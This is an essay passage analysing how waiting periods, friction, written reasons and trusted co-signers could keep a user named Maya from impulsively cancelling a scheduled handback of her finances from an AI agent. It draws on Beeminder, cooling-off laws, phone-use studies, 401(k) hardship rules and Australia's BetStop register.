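Dai and Fishbach explain this differently. They argue that people come to value what they have waited for, which makes the gap between a good option and a better one seem larger. To test this without giving anyone extra time to think, they made some students feel they had been waiting by asking how long it had been since they last ate Godiva chocolates. The question raised the share who would wait for a bigger box from 38% to 66%. But when the choice was whether to pay $3 to get one box six weeks sooner, the same question lowered the share willing to wait from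 70% to 52%.

Imas and colleagues object that the lottery study cannot show the effect of thinking alone, because people may learn something new or talk to others during a wait of several weeks. If waiting helps Maya by giving her time to think, it should improve her decision whatever she is inclined to do. But if people grow fonder of whatever they are waiting for, a week spent looking forward to the agent's return could make her want it more. Neither team studied people trying to undo their own plans, and the stakes were an afternoon's work, some flour or a small prize.

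### Beeminder's one-week rule

Beeminder, a service that helps people keep to their goals, has used a waiting period for years. Its users stake money on goals they set themselves. Beeminder's *What is the akrasia horizon?* explains that users can choose at any time to make a goal easier, schedule a break, lower the stake or quit, but the change takes effect seven days later. (Akrasia means acting against one's own better judgement.) A few settings, such as the time of day when a goal falls due, are exempt.

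The company chose a week partly because of a study of online grocery orders, in which people bought more ice cream and fewer vegetables for delivery the next day than the next week. The study suggests a week is long enough, but a shorter wait might have worked as well. The company also relied on "raw guesswork" and the convenience of a unit everyone understands, and it says years of experience have since supported the choice. It gives no figures on how often users ask to quit, or how many change their minds during the week. Its users also signed up because they wanted a rule like this, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of how other people would respond to one.

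Beeminder pointed out in an April 2026 post that a user who is more than a week ahead on a goal can quit and stop work the same day, because the decision to quit takes effect before the safety margin runs out. The company presents this exemption as a reward for diligence and admits that anyone disciplined enough to stay a week ahead would not need the service.

Maya could get the same exemption without earning it. If no bills fall due in the first week of June, or the agent has paid them early, she can ask for the agent back on 1 June, do nothing for a week and never open an account. She might do this even if some bills were due. Suppose ignoring them for a week would cost her 3 in late fees. On 1 June she values that outcome at 0.5 × −3 = −1.5 and taking over at −2, so she ignores the bills. The earlier calculation assumed that she would do the work once the bills were hers, but with these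 numbers she would do it only if ignoring them for a week cost her more than 4.

### How rarely consumers use cooling-off rights

Many countries give buyers a different kind of waiting period, a cooling-off right to cancel certain contracts within a few days of signing. This lets someone who gave in to a pushy salesman reconsider after the salesman leaves. American federal rules usually allow three days.

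Few people seem to use cooling-off periods. Research assistants for Sovern's *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014) telephoned American businesses, mostly home-improvement contractors, and found 155 that gave customers written notice of the right to cancel within three days. Of these, 35% said customers never cancelled in that time, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did. These figures are based on the recollections of the one business in ten that agreed to answer questions, but Sovern describes two older surveys that also found few cancellations. Both were sponsored in 1981 by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. In one, researchers questioned more than 1,400 consumers and found nobody who had used the right to cancel a doorstep purchase. In the other, company executives put cancellations at 0.3% of contracts.

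Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009) estimates from a survey of 1,500 people that about 8% of consumers in the Australian state had used a cooling-off right in the previous two years. This is a share of people, each of whom may have signed several contracts, so it is compatible with a much lower cancellation rate per contract. Those who cancelled often did so just after signing or just before the period ended.

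Buyers may rarely cancel because most are content, so low use doesn't prove that cooling-off periods fail. In the 1981 consumer survey, only seven people said they had been dissatisfied before their purchase arrived. But 82% had to wait more than three days for delivery, so their right to cancel had expired before they could see what they had bought. In Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern said that sellers might also offer better deals because they know customers can cancel.

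Some people who would benefit from cancelling do not seem to do so. In Sovern's survey, 53% of businesses that gave only written notice of the right to cancel reported no cancellations at all, compared with 27% of those that also mentioned it aloud. In Victoria, 29% of consumers thought cancelling was too hard even with a cooling-off right, and 25% felt uncomfortable doing so. In *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*, Harrison describes an online survey on cooling-off choices that he and Josh Newton conducted with 759 people. Respondents tended to keep what they had chosen, even when the alternative was better by their own standards. Harrison attributes this to the value people place on things they already own and to the effort of admitting a mistake.

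Under all these rights, the contract stands unless the buyer cancels it. The equivalent for Maya would be a button that cancelled the handback at once and gave her a week to reverse the decision. On this evidence, she would probably let the week pass without reversing it. A waiting period is more likely to work if the override takes effect only after the wait.

### How long to wait

In the beta-delta model, a wait of one day is enough, because beta applies the same extra discount to every day after today. People's sense of "now" may be shorter than a day. Imas and colleagues cite an experiment in which present bias disappeared once the earliest reward was ten minutes away. Waiting periods in existing schemes vary widely. GAMSTOP makes people wait at least 24 hours before they can gamble again, and BetStop, the Australian self-exclusion register, has a seven-day wait.

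The longer the wait, the more likely it is that an emergency will come too late for someone to give notice. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that something will go wrong which makes 1 June a terrible day to take over. With a one-day wait, the chance that this happens too late for Maya to give notice is 1%, and the plan is worth 6 − 20 × 0.01 = 5.8. With a week's wait, the chance is about 7% and the plan is worth about 4.6. With a 30-day wait, the chance is 26% and the plan is worth about 0.8.

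Consumer Affairs Victoria recommends matching the length of a waiting period to the problem. A short period is enough for someone to get away from a salesman or calm down, but finding and consulting an expert takes longer. An evening's reluctance to open the accounts should pass quickly, so Maya needs only a day or two for that. The risk that she will ignore the bills while she waits calls for a longer period, because neglect has to become expensive before the override takes effect. She can partly resolve this conflict by scheduling the handback just before the rent and the credit card payment are due, so that even a few days of neglect will be expensive and the wait can stay short.

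### Who runs the finances during the wait

The waiting period would have almost no effect if the agent stayed in charge while Maya's request was pending. She would press the button on 1 June and get what she wanted immediately, because nothing would change for her during the week or after it. Asking her again on 8 June would not help, because she would again face the chore right away and taking over would look worth −2.5. The handback therefore has to go ahead on its date unless she gave notice in time.

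Lawmakers face a similar choice when they decide whether buyers can have the goods during a cooling-off period. Having the goods early lets buyers find out what they have bought, but it can make the deal hard to undo. Consumer Affairs Victoria notes that critics of European credit rules suggested lenders hold back the money until the period is over, because someone who has already spent a loan may be unable to pay it back. Maya's waiting period gives her both the delay and the experience, because she runs her own finances while she waits for the agent to return. By the end of the week, she knows what the work is like.

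An emergency is the obvious reason to let Maya skip the wait, but waivers can become routine. Buyers in Victoria rarely waive their cooling-off rights except on used cars, where they do so in 30 to 40% of sales at some dealers. Many of these buyers first learned that they were signing a waiver when they came to collect the car. For homes, the state lets buyers waive the right only after taking legal advice. A safer exception for Maya would require the kind of proof that the Philippine bank required, such as a hospital document.

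The agent could also pay whatever falls due during a documented emergency and leave the review of the accounts to her. If that kept the burden of taking over at 20 instead of 30, she would lose 4 instead of 14, and the waiting period would be better than free cancellation as long as the chance of an emergency was below 60%.

### Automatic effect or confirmation

When the week is over, the override could take effect automatically or only if Maya confirms it. If it is automatic, the agent returns unless she acts to stop it. She may have asked for the agent back in a bad mood on 1 June, found by 5 June that the bills were manageable, and still not bother to withdraw the request. Requiring confirmation would keep the plan in place if she did nothing.

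Harrison proposes a confirmation step for door-to-door sales and unsolicited sales calls. The contract would lapse unless the buyer contacted the company 24 to 48 hours after signing to confirm it. He and Newton found that about 30% of people responded only when the seller got in touch, and he recommends that sellers be unable to contact buyers during this time. The company behind Maya's agent is in the seller's position, so it should tell her about the confirmation step when she files the request and not prompt her to confirm afterwards.

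The experiment with the tables of zeros also favours confirmation, because people chose differently after the hour's wait than before it. But people with good reasons can also forget to confirm. If Maya is spending her days at the hospital, she may miss the confirmation and have to start the week's wait again. She should have a day or two to confirm, and an override based on a documented emergency should not need confirmation.

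### Requests that expire

Even with a confirmation step, Maya could avoid the wait if requests never expire. She could file one in January, let the week run out, and then be in effect free to cancel at will, with a single tap on 1 June. Filing early would seem prudent, since it carries no penalty and could save her from a loss of 14 if her mother fell ill. If she is naive, she will expect to use the request only for that, but she will also use it on an ordinary 1 June, when she faces the chore.

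Requests should therefore lapse if she does not confirm them within the day or two allowed. She could still time a request so that she could confirm it on 1 June, so the rule must also require her to confirm no later than the day before the handback she wants to stop. On 31 May the evening's work is still in the future, so she will prefer to do it unless something has really changed.

Overrides that take effect automatically are harder to protect. Maya can always take control back without notice, so she could file a request on 25 May, intending to withdraw it on 1 June if all was well. When the day came, she would not want to withdraw it. If the override required confirmation, she could try the same thing, but on 31 May, after a week's thought, she would have to declare that she wanted the agent to stay, which is harder to pass off as a precaution.

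## Graduated friction and required reasons

If trouble arises at the last minute, a waiting period prevents Maya from cancelling in time. With friction, she can keep the agent in charge even on 1 June itself, but she has to spend effort, time or money, for example by filling in a long form or paying a fee. Nobody can refuse her or has to judge her reasons. The hope is that this will deter her on a tired evening but not when her mother is in hospital.

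### How much friction Maya needs

On 1 June, with a beta of 0.5, taking over is worth −2 to Maya and cancelling is worth 0. Let c be the cost of an override, in the same units as the chore. She pays it on the spot, so present bias does not shrink it. Cancelling is now worth −c, and she prefers to take over if

−c < −2, so c > 2

If she is naive, she would rather postpone by a week, which looks worth +2.5. Stopping that takes more friction:

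2.5 − c < −2, so c > 4.5

In the worst emergency considered so far, the burden of taking over rises to 30. Taking over is then worth −30 + 8 = −22, so she will accept any friction below 22 to cancel. The same method gives a limit for each of the other reasons she might have.

| Maya's situation on 1 June | Value of taking over | What she wants to do | Friction that would stop her |
|---|---|---|---|
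| Tired | −2 | Cancel | More than 2 |
| Tired and naive | −2 | Postpone by a week | More than 4.5 |
| Cares less about control, which is now worth 8 | −6 | Cancel | More than 6 |
| Moving abroad, so control is worth only 2 | −9 | Cancel | More than 9 |
| Mother in hospital, burden of 20 | −12 | Cancel | More than 12 |
| Mother in hospital, burden of 30 | −22 | Cancel | More than 22 |

A friction of 5 stops both of the impulsive overrides and none of the others. Like a lock, it would have to apply for the rest of June too. The whole evening's work has an unpleasantness of 10 for her, so a friction of 5 amounts to about half an evening of something equally unpleasant, which is far more than an "Are you sure?" screen imposes.

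On an ordinary day, this rule gets her to take over, which is worth 6 from the long-run perspective if she then does the work. If the burden is 30 and the emergency is over within a week, she pays 5 to postpone and takes over on 8 June, which leaves her with 15 − 10 − 5 = 0. With a probability p of such an emergency, the plan is worth

6 × (1 − p) + 0 × p = 6 − 6p

At a 20% chance, that comes to 4.8. In the earlier example, which used the same chance, a week's notice was worth 3.9 and a lock was worth 2.

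The right amount of friction depends on how biased Maya is. With a beta of 0.3, a naive Maya would accept up to 6.7 of friction to postpone on an ordinary evening, so a friction of 5 would not stop her. With a beta of 0.7, she would accept only 4.4 to cancel after a real change in her values, so the same friction would hold her to a plan she no longer wants. A company that set one level of friction for all its users would make both errors.

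### Prices that are too low

A small amount of friction can leave someone worse off than no friction. A friction of 3 is enough to stop Maya from cancelling on 1 June, but postponing still looks worth 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. That beats taking over at −2, so a naive Maya accepts the friction and puts the handback off until 8 June. That day, taking over looks worth −2.5 and postponing 2 − 3 = −1, so she postpones again. By 6 July she has postponed six times, lost 18 to friction, and still not taken over. Without friction, she would have lost the benefit of the plan but not the 18.

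Graduated friction avoids this by raising the penalty with each override. If the penalty is 3 for the first override and 6 for the second, she postpones once, finds on 8 June that another week would be worth 2 − 6 = −4, and takes over. She ends up with 15 − 10 − 3 = 2. A flat penalty of 5 would give her 6 on an ordinary day but 0 in an emergency, when graduated friction does better because the penalty for her first override is smaller. The flat penalty still does better on average unless the chance of an emergency is above two in three.

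Rising friction is more useful as a backstop for people whose bias is stronger than the rule allowed for. If the friction starts at 5 and then doubles, a naive Maya with a beta of 0.3 cancels once and then takes over on 8 June.

### Friction weighs more on people in trouble

All these calculations are based on the assumption that the friction is equally hard for Maya every day. But a form that is tedious on a normal evening may be nearly impossible to fill in when she has a high fever.

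Suppose Maya has flu on 1 June, which doubles the burden of taking over from 10 to 20. Taking over is then worth −20 + 8 = −12. If the burden of the form were still 5, she would gladly fill it in and postpone. But if the fever triples that burden to 15, postponing is worth 2.5 − 15 = −12.5, slightly worse than taking over. The form then deters her from postponing even though she has good reason to, and she does the accounts while ill, which leaves her with 16 − 20 = −4.

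This happens when an illness or crisis multiplies the burden of the friction by more than it multiplies the burden of the chore. Forms, puzzles and telephone queues are risky because they take time and concentration, which people in trouble are short of. Even those who get through are left worse off. If the hospital emergency triples the friction as well as the chore, Maya still postpones, but she ends up with 15 − 10 − 15 = −10 instead of 0. At a 20% chance of an emergency, the plan is then worth 2.8, less than it was with a week's notice.

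Charging a fee instead of requiring a form would save the user effort, but $50 that one person barely notices could be another person's grocery money. If the company kept the fee, it would also make money each time a user cancelled a plan to take control back from the AI.

A better option may be to use part of the takeover as the friction. To postpone, Maya would have to do half of the work, perhaps by reading through the transactions and leaving the passwords for later. A naive Maya would probably still postpone once, since that looks worth −5 + 0.5 × (15 − 5) = 0. But on 8 June, postponing again would mean doing the remaining half. That would save her no effort, so she takes over and ends up with 15 − 10 = 5. In an emergency that didn't change how much effort the friction took, she would also get 5, because the work she had done would still count towards the takeover. The work would be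 wasted only for someone who meant to cancel for good.

### What small obstacles do on phones

Most of the experimental evidence on friction comes from people trying to use their phones less. For *LocknType*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2019) recruited 40 Android users from an online university community, all of whom wanted to cut down. For a week they used their phones as usual. For the next two weeks, whenever they opened a browser, a social media app or an entertainment app, they first had to complete one of three tasks, chosen at random by the software.

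| Task | Average time to complete | Openings it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Press "OK" | 1.85 seconds | 13.1% |
| Type 10 digits | 7.2 seconds | 27.4% |
| Type 30 digits | 17 seconds | 47.5% |

More friction stopped more openings, as the calculation predicts. But inconvenience alone can hardly explain why a two-second pause stopped one opening in eight. Some participants said the pause was all they needed, because their problem was opening apps without thinking. A pause might similarly stop Maya if she taps the button by reflex when the handback message appears. It will help less if she has been dreading the evening for days and taps the button deliberately.

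Participants opened the target apps about half as often as before, but the time they spent on them fell by only 8%, which was not statistically significant. They spent about a third more time on other apps, and their total phone time did not fall. Once they had got past the friction, they stayed in the target apps longer, and the average session grew from 84 seconds to 158. If Maya faced the same friction whether an override lasted a week or a year, she would have a reason to ask for the year, so the friction should increase with the length of the override.

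The interviews give some idea of whom the friction stopped. One participant typed the digits every time because they needed to look up words to follow a lecture, which is how friction should work. Another typed all 30 because they had nothing else to do. Someone who felt low said they would complete any task for the comfort of browsing social media. People were more likely to give up when they were tired, walking or had only one hand free. So the task let through some people with urgent needs, but it also favoured those with time to spare. One participant got round it by trying three browsers until one showed a shorter number. Maya could similarly avoid the friction by signing up for a competitor's agent.

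Heavier obstacles work better and annoy people more. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *GoalKeeper*, had participants set a daily limit on their phone use and try three versions of an app for a week each, in varying order. After they passed the limit:

- the first version only warned them
- the second locked the phone for 1 minute, allowed 15 minutes of use, locked it for 5 minutes, and continued in this way with locks of up to an hour
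- the third locked the phone until midnight, except for calls.

The analysis covered 36 people, after the researchers excluded four with missing data and four who had found a way round the lock. The stronger the lockout, the more use fell. The warning cut weekday use by 32 minutes a day, but this was not statistically significant. Participants nevertheless liked the midnight lock least and the graduated version best, preferring it even to the warning. Some set looser limits in advance because they feared the midnight lock. One had used a navigation app to drive to an unfamiliar shopping mall, and the phone locked on the way back.

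The hold on that driver was clearly wrongful, but it would appear as a success in the usage figures. All of these studies have the same problem, because they measure how far friction reduces use but not how often it stops people who had good reason to continue.

Friction can also come after the decision. *InteractOut* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) left apps open but made them slightly unpleasant to use, for instance by delaying taps or slowing swipes. In a five-week field experiment with 42 people, this reduced time on the chosen apps by 15.6% more than an ordinary timed lockout did and openings by 16.5% more, and acceptance was 25.3% higher. Grüning and Popova (2025), in *Mindless Entry or Timeless Engagement*, registered a trial comparing a delay before an app opens with a delay after a set amount of use.

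For Maya, the equivalent would be an agent that stayed in charge after an override but made her approve every payment. She could get through a crisis without filling in a form first, and each approval would remind her that the handback was still pending. But on 1 June those approvals are in the future, so she gives their burden only half its weight. They would have to be twice as burdensome as a form to deter her as much that day.

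### The missing comparison of delays

The trial best placed to show how much friction an override needs has not yet done so. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults and gave a random 60% of them an app for setting daily limits on other apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. The app users were also randomly assigned to five groups with different rules for getting more time once they reached a limit. One group could continue immediately, three had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and the fifth could not extend the limit at all. Each group had roughly 230 people, several times as many as any of the other phone studies.

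Averaged across all five groups, the limits reduced use of six tempting apps, including Facebook and YouTube, by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. Everyone, including the group that could not extend the limits, could switch them off permanently, but only about 4% did. This supports the idea that people will keep a limit they can escape. But the average doesn't show whether a 20-minute delay worked better than a 2-minute one, or whether either worked better than no delay.

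In a plan filed in May 2020, *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2020) promised charts of how often each group extended its limits and how much it used the apps. The main paper left that comparison for a separate one. In a June 2026 policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) still described that work, with Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer, as forthcoming. An online appendix to Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital Addiction* shows that between 93% and 95% of people in every group completed the last survey, so the stricter versions did not drive participants out of the study, although participants were being paid to stay.

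In the brief, Allcott and colleagues make a case for short delays. If temptation fades within minutes, someone deciding now whether to use an app in five minutes will choose much as they would have in advance. They also call the right level of friction an open question. Even a clear answer would apply only partly to Maya, because the pull of a video may fade in five minutes, but after a five-minute wait on 1 June she would still have the whole evening's work to do.

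### Limits with an escape clause

Friction makes cancelling equally hard whatever Maya's reason is. The alternative is to ask for her reason and perhaps check it. In *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (2020), the economists Marina Halac and Pierre Yared studied when checking is worthwhile. In their model, one party sets limits for another who knows the circumstances better but leans towards doing too much, such as a saver who is tempted to overspend. A check reveals the truth but costs something. They proved that if checks are cheap enough, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause. The biased party can do anything up to the limit without explanation, but has to ask for a check to go well beyond it, and is then allowed whatever the circumstances justify. If checks are more expensive, a different rule may be better, such as checking only middling requests.

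In Maya's case, Maya in January sets the limit, and Maya in June is the better informed but biased party. The limit might allow her to postpone once by two or three days without giving a reason. A longer postponement would require proof.

Whether an escape clause helps her depends on k, the loss from checking her case, including her trouble in getting the documents. In the hospital emergency with a burden of 30, a lock without exceptions leaves her with −14. With an escape clause, she proves her case, takes back control a week later and gets 15 − 10 − k = 5 − k, so the clause is worth having if k is below 19. If k is below 5, the clause is also better than a friction of 5, which left her with 0.

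A smaller problem, such as a cold, might raise the burden only from 10 to 12. Taking over on 1 June would then still leave her with 16 − 12 = 4. Postponing would give her 5 − k, so a check would be worthwhile only if k were less than 1. An escape clause should therefore cover a hospital stay but not a cold, even if the cold is real.

The Philippine bank's savings account worked this way, using hospital bills and death certificates as evidence. But Halac and Yared's result depends on checks that reveal the truth, and many rules in use today only require people to state their reasons.

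### Malta's written explanation

Under the online gambling rule described in the Malta Gaming Authority's *Remote Gaming*, a gambler who has excluded themselves can ask the gambling business at any time to shorten or end the ban. They must explain in writing why they imposed it and how their circumstances have changed since. The business can accept or refuse. If it accepts, the account stays closed for at least another 24 hours, or seven days if the ban had no end date.

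"What has changed?" is a good question to require an answer to, because it comes close to the earlier test of what Maya would have accepted in January. The rule would let her cancel because she had moved abroad, but not because she was tired one evening.

Letting the gambling business judge the request is harder to defend, because the business stands to make money if the customer returns. The authority's description mentions no evidence the customer must supply, so a business that wanted its customer back could accept almost any letter. The company behind Maya's agent would be in a similar position if it earned more while the agent stayed in charge. GAMSTOP avoids the problem by refusing all early exits, and BetStop avoids it by requiring a sworn statement.

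### Hardship withdrawals: a signature or a document

American retirement plans offer some evidence on what happens when a written statement replaces documentary proof. Many workers save in a 401(k), a plan run through their employer, and generally cannot withdraw the money while they still work there. Most plans make an exception for an immediate and heavy financial need, such as medical bills, a funeral or a threatened eviction. Employers used to collect bills and notices as proof. Since the SECURE 2.0 Act of 2022, they can rely on the worker's written statement that the need is real, that the withdrawal is no larger than necessary and that no other money is reasonably available.

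Hardship withdrawals have become more common since then. Vanguard, one of the largest managers of these plans, reported in its annual *How America Saves* that 2.8% of savers made one in 2022 and 4.8% in 2024. The easier procedure may explain part of the increase, but prices had also risen sharply, and automatic enrolment had brought in more workers with little money outside the plan. The figures also don't show whether the additional withdrawals were wrongful releases or went to people in real need who would once have given up on the paperwork.

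More than 95% of savers made no hardship withdrawal in 2024, even though a signed statement could be enough to get one. But the money is usually taxable, and people under 59½ often pay an extra 10%. The low figure therefore reflects both the need to give a reason and the financial penalty, and Maya's rule would need a comparable deterrent before she could expect the same restraint.

The same law created a smaller exception that might suit her better. Plans can let workers withdraw up to $1,000 a year for an emergency on their own word, without the extra tax. They cannot then make another emergency withdrawal for three years unless they first repay the money or make at least that much in new contributions. False claims do limited damage because the sum is small and people cannot keep repeating them. Maya's plan could similarly allow one short postponement a year on her word alone and require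 documents for anything longer.

### When an AI can write the reason

Requiring a written reason might stop an impulsive override because writing it takes effort or because it makes Maya think. But a paragraph might take her only ten minutes, far less than the half an evening implied by her numbers, and the agent could draft it in seconds. Agents such as Muse can already fill out forms, so much of the other paperwork that a company might use as friction would become just as easy. Friction will slow Maya down only if it requires something that an agent cannot supply for her, such as her money or her own attention.

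The case for making Maya think is better, though none of these studies tested it directly. In the experiment with tables of zeros, people made more patient choices after an hour with the options, without being asked to write anything. Some participants who faced the digit task reconsidered after a two-second pause. Asking Maya what has changed since January could prompt similar reflection if she answers in her own words. If she only approves a draft, she can avoid both typing an answer and thinking about it.

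Writing down her reasons might also harden her decision, since people who have just written a good argument for cancelling may find it convincing. An agent with access to her calendar and messages would be even better at writing one. It could cite a dentist's appointment, a cousin's visit and a deadline at work as reasons to wait until July. These would all be real, but her actual reason would still be that she did not feel like doing the accounts.

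A good explanation is therefore poor evidence that she has a good reason. It would be more useful for her to decide in January which events would justify cancelling and who could confirm them. A hospital or an employer could then send the confirmation directly, which would be easier for her in a crisis and harder to fake than a document she uploaded herself. On 1 June the agent could show her the reasons she gave in January for wanting control back and ask whether they still hold.

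Some good reasons for cancelling can't be documented. If Maya has stopped caring about running her own finances, no institution can certify it, so she couldn't cancel under an escape clause that required documents. She can give better evidence by asking to cancel in April, well before the work is due.

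## Consent or notice of a trusted person

Maya's sister might be able to tell if Maya has stopped caring about her finances, which no institution can certify, because she has heard Maya talk about the bills for months. If Maya rang her on 1 June, she could probably also work out whether Maya faced a crisis or just an unpleasant evening. A waiting period treats those two cases alike, and friction separates them only by how much inconvenience Maya will tolerate.

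Her sister also doesn't have to do the accounts, so she can weigh the effort of 10 against the benefit of 16 much as Maya did in January. But she has an immediate reason of her own to agree, because refusing means an awkward conversation and agreeing takes a second.

### Four powers to give a second person

| Power | What Maya has to do to override | If her sister disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Nothing extra; the AI company tells her sister | The override still goes ahead |
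| Consultation | Talk to her sister first | The override still goes ahead |
| Consent | Get her sister's agreement | The override does not go ahead |
| Release | Give a week's notice, unless her sister waives it | Maya waits out the week |

A person who only receives notice is a support person, and one whose consent Maya needs is a co-signer. Consultation lies in between, since Maya must hear her sister's opinion but can ignore it. The power of release, which lets her sister waive the wait, is useful only alongside a waiting period. Her sister could use it to help in an emergency, but also to let an impulsive request through.

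### What a co-signer's judgement is worth

Suppose Maya's co-signer is her sister. Her sister approves 30% of impulsive requests because she finds it hard to say no, and refuses 10% of genuine ones because she misjudges how serious they are. For simplicity, assume an approved override ends the plan, which is then worth 0.

On an ordinary day, a Maya with a beta of 0.5 asks to cancel, and seven times out of ten she has to take over after all:

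0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 0 = 4.2

In an emergency that raises the burden to 30, a refusal leaves her with −14:

0.9 × 0 − 0.1 × 14 = −1.4

With a probability p of such an emergency, the plan is worth

4.2 × (1 − p) − 1.4 × p = 4.2 − 5.6p

Requiring a week's notice has a value of 6 − 20p, where p is the rate of emergencies that come too late for Maya to give notice. Having her sister co-sign is better when p is above 12.5%. Below that, the notice period is better, because her sister's tendency to agree too easily harms Maya more than the inflexibility of the wait does.

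That threshold depends heavily on the co-signer.

| Co-signer | Impulsive requests approved | Genuine requests refused | Value of the plan | Better than a week's notice if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's sister | 30% | 10% | 4.2 − 5.6p | 12.5% |
| Firm but fair | 10% | 10% | 5.4 − 6.8p | 4.5% |
| Suspicious of everything | 10% | 50% | 5.4 − 12.4p | 8% |
| Soft-hearted | 60% | 0% | 2.4 − 2.4p | 20% |
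| Always agrees | 100% | 0% | 0 | 30% |

These percentages are assumptions, and real ones would be hard to measure because only Maya knows her motive. With a friction of 5, the plan is worth 6 − 6p, which in theory is also better than relying on her sister. But if a crisis triples the friction, the plan is worth 6 − 16p, and relying on her sister is better once p exceeds about 17%.

A refusal also has to stand for a while. If Maya could ask again on each of the next two evenings, and her sister judged each request afresh, the chance of three refusals would be only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%.

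### Why notice alone may work

A support person can't stop Maya, but Maya may not want to admit to her sister that she is cancelling because she feels tired. That embarrassment is a kind of friction, with the advantage that it usually shrinks when the reason is good. Suppose that confessing to a tired evening costs Maya 5, while reporting that their mother is in hospital costs her nothing. On an ordinary 1 June, postponing looks worth 2.5 − 5 = −2.5, slightly worse than taking over at −2, so she does the work and gains 6. In an emergency she postpones and gains 5 a week later. The plan is then worth

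6 × (1 − p) + 5 × p = 6 − p

This rule works better than any other so far, but only if Maya cares what her sister thinks and tells her the truth. The message also has to go out immediately. If her sister would not hear until the following week, Maya would give the embarrassment only half its weight, or 2.5, which is too little to stop her from postponing.

Breza and Chandrasekhar (2019), in *Social Networks, Reputation, and Commitment*, tested the effect of notice on savers in 60 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka. They helped about 1,300 people set six-month savings goals and save in bank or post office accounts that allowed withdrawals at any time. Some savers, chosen at random, also had a monitor, another villager who heard every two weeks how much they had saved but had no power over the money. Researchers visited all the savers every two weeks and reminded them of their goals.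 Monitors earned a small payment if their saver reached half the goal, and a larger one if the saver reached all of it. Breza and Chandrasekhar found no sign that savers adjusted their balances to trigger these payments, but they did not test monitoring without the payments.

In half of the villages, the researchers assigned the monitors at random. Savers there who had a monitor built up 36% more total savings than those without one. The effect was larger when the monitor had many connections in the village or was socially close to the saver. 63% of monitors told other people about the saver's progress, and 40% of savers heard gossip about themselves. Breza and Chandrasekhar think savers wanted to look responsible, though they do not claim that this was the only reason.

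Fifteen months after the trial ended, savers who had been assigned a monitor reported fewer unexpected expenses, such as illnesses, that they lacked the money to cover. This suggests that strong social pressure to keep saving had not left them less able to cope with emergencies.

Maya would choose her own support person, and the results for chosen monitors are less clear. In the other 30 villages, savers took turns, in random order, picking a monitor. They saved no more than unmonitored people in the same villages, but were about 6 percentage points more likely to reach their goal. Only one saver in eight across the study reached theirs. The comparison may understate the effect, because unmonitored people in these villages saved unusually large amounts. Breza and Chandrasekhar suspect this happened because choosing monitors got the whole village talking about savings. Savers who chose a monitor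 saved about 30% more than unmonitored savers in the random-assignment villages, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The villagers also had more to lose than Maya, whose sister is unlikely to think much less of her for leaving an AI in charge of the electricity bill. They relied on their neighbours for loans and other help, and savers with a good reputation could expect more of it. Breza and Chandrasekhar doubt the effect would be as strong in cities, where people have more alternatives.

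### BetStop's five safeguards

BetStop, the Australian register through which people ban themselves from online and telephone betting, combines notice and consultation with several of the rules discussed earlier. It opened in August 2023, and bans last from three months to a lifetime. The legislation, published on the Federal Register of Legislation (2019), lets people leave early if they follow a set procedure:

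1. They wait until they have been on the register for three months. People who have been on it before are exempt from this step.
2. They discuss the decision with a counsellor, psychologist, general practitioner or listed support service.
3. They apply in writing and enclose a statutory declaration, a formal signed statement, that this discussion took place within the past three months.
4. The register's operator tells their support people about the application.
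5. They can withdraw the application during the next seven days. If they don't, the operator removes them from the register at the start of the eighth day.

Nobody in this procedure can refuse the application. The counsellor does not have to agree with the decision or assess the gambler's mental capacity to make it, and the operator has to remove anyone who completes the steps. But the gambler can name up to five support people, who learn about the application while the ban is still in force and so have a week to talk the gambler out of it. BetStop's *What to expect* explains that they are also told when the gambler extends the ban and when it is about to end, so that they know when to have "an informed conversation".

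The legislation also makes it an offence for a betting company to offer people a benefit, or do anything else, to get them to leave the register. A similar rule would stop the company behind Maya's agent from offering her a free month if she cancelled the handback.

The discussion with a counsellor can be almost three months old, which is one weakness of BetStop's rule. A gambler could see a doctor in March, when betting held little appeal, and use that appointment to support an application in June. If Maya had to consult her sister, the conversation should happen within a few days of the request. Maya would also need a quick way to cancel in an emergency, which BetStop doesn't have.

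### BetStop's first two years

The Australian government appointed Richard Eccles to lead a legally required review of the register. By 1 December 2025, 53,308 people had registered. In *Report of the Statutory Review of BetStop*, Eccles (2025) reported that around 2% had cancelled early, which the operator considered higher than expected. Only about one in ten active users had named a support person. People who cancelled early were less likely to have named one.

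Gamblers with a support person may be more likely to stay on the register because they were more determined to begin with. In the review, 70% of current users with a support person had chosen a lifetime ban, compared with 56% of those without one. Most people who name a support person do so when they sign up, when they also choose the length of the ban, so the support person has had little chance to influence that choice. Someone who bans himself for life and tells his wife is probably more determined than someone who does neither, and he might be just as unlikely to cancel if she never received a message. To find out what the messages achieve, researchers would have to assign them at random, as Breza and Chandrasekhar did with monitors.

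The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which regulates online betting, also commissioned a survey of 381 current and former users. According to ACMA's *National Self-exclusion Register research* (2025), 14% had tried to cancel early but only 2% had succeeded. Interviewers spoke to a few of those who had tried. All had given up because they found it complicated to arrange to see a counsellor or doctor, and all were glad to still be on the register. One user said that if leaving were easy, they would already have done it.

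These interviews come closer than the cancellation rate to showing that the procedure stops impulsive exits. But only 3% of the people invited to take the survey completed it, and nearly nine in ten of those were still on the register. People who had left, or who resented how hard it was to leave, had little chance to be heard. People who had named a support person were also overrepresented, making up 24% of the sample, more than twice their share of the register.

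The two sources also disagree about who cancels. In the survey, mainly people with bans of less than a year did. Eccles, relying on the operator, reported that people with longer bans were more likely to cancel. The operator's account is probably more reliable, because the operator sees everyone on the register and because people with long bans have more time to change their minds.

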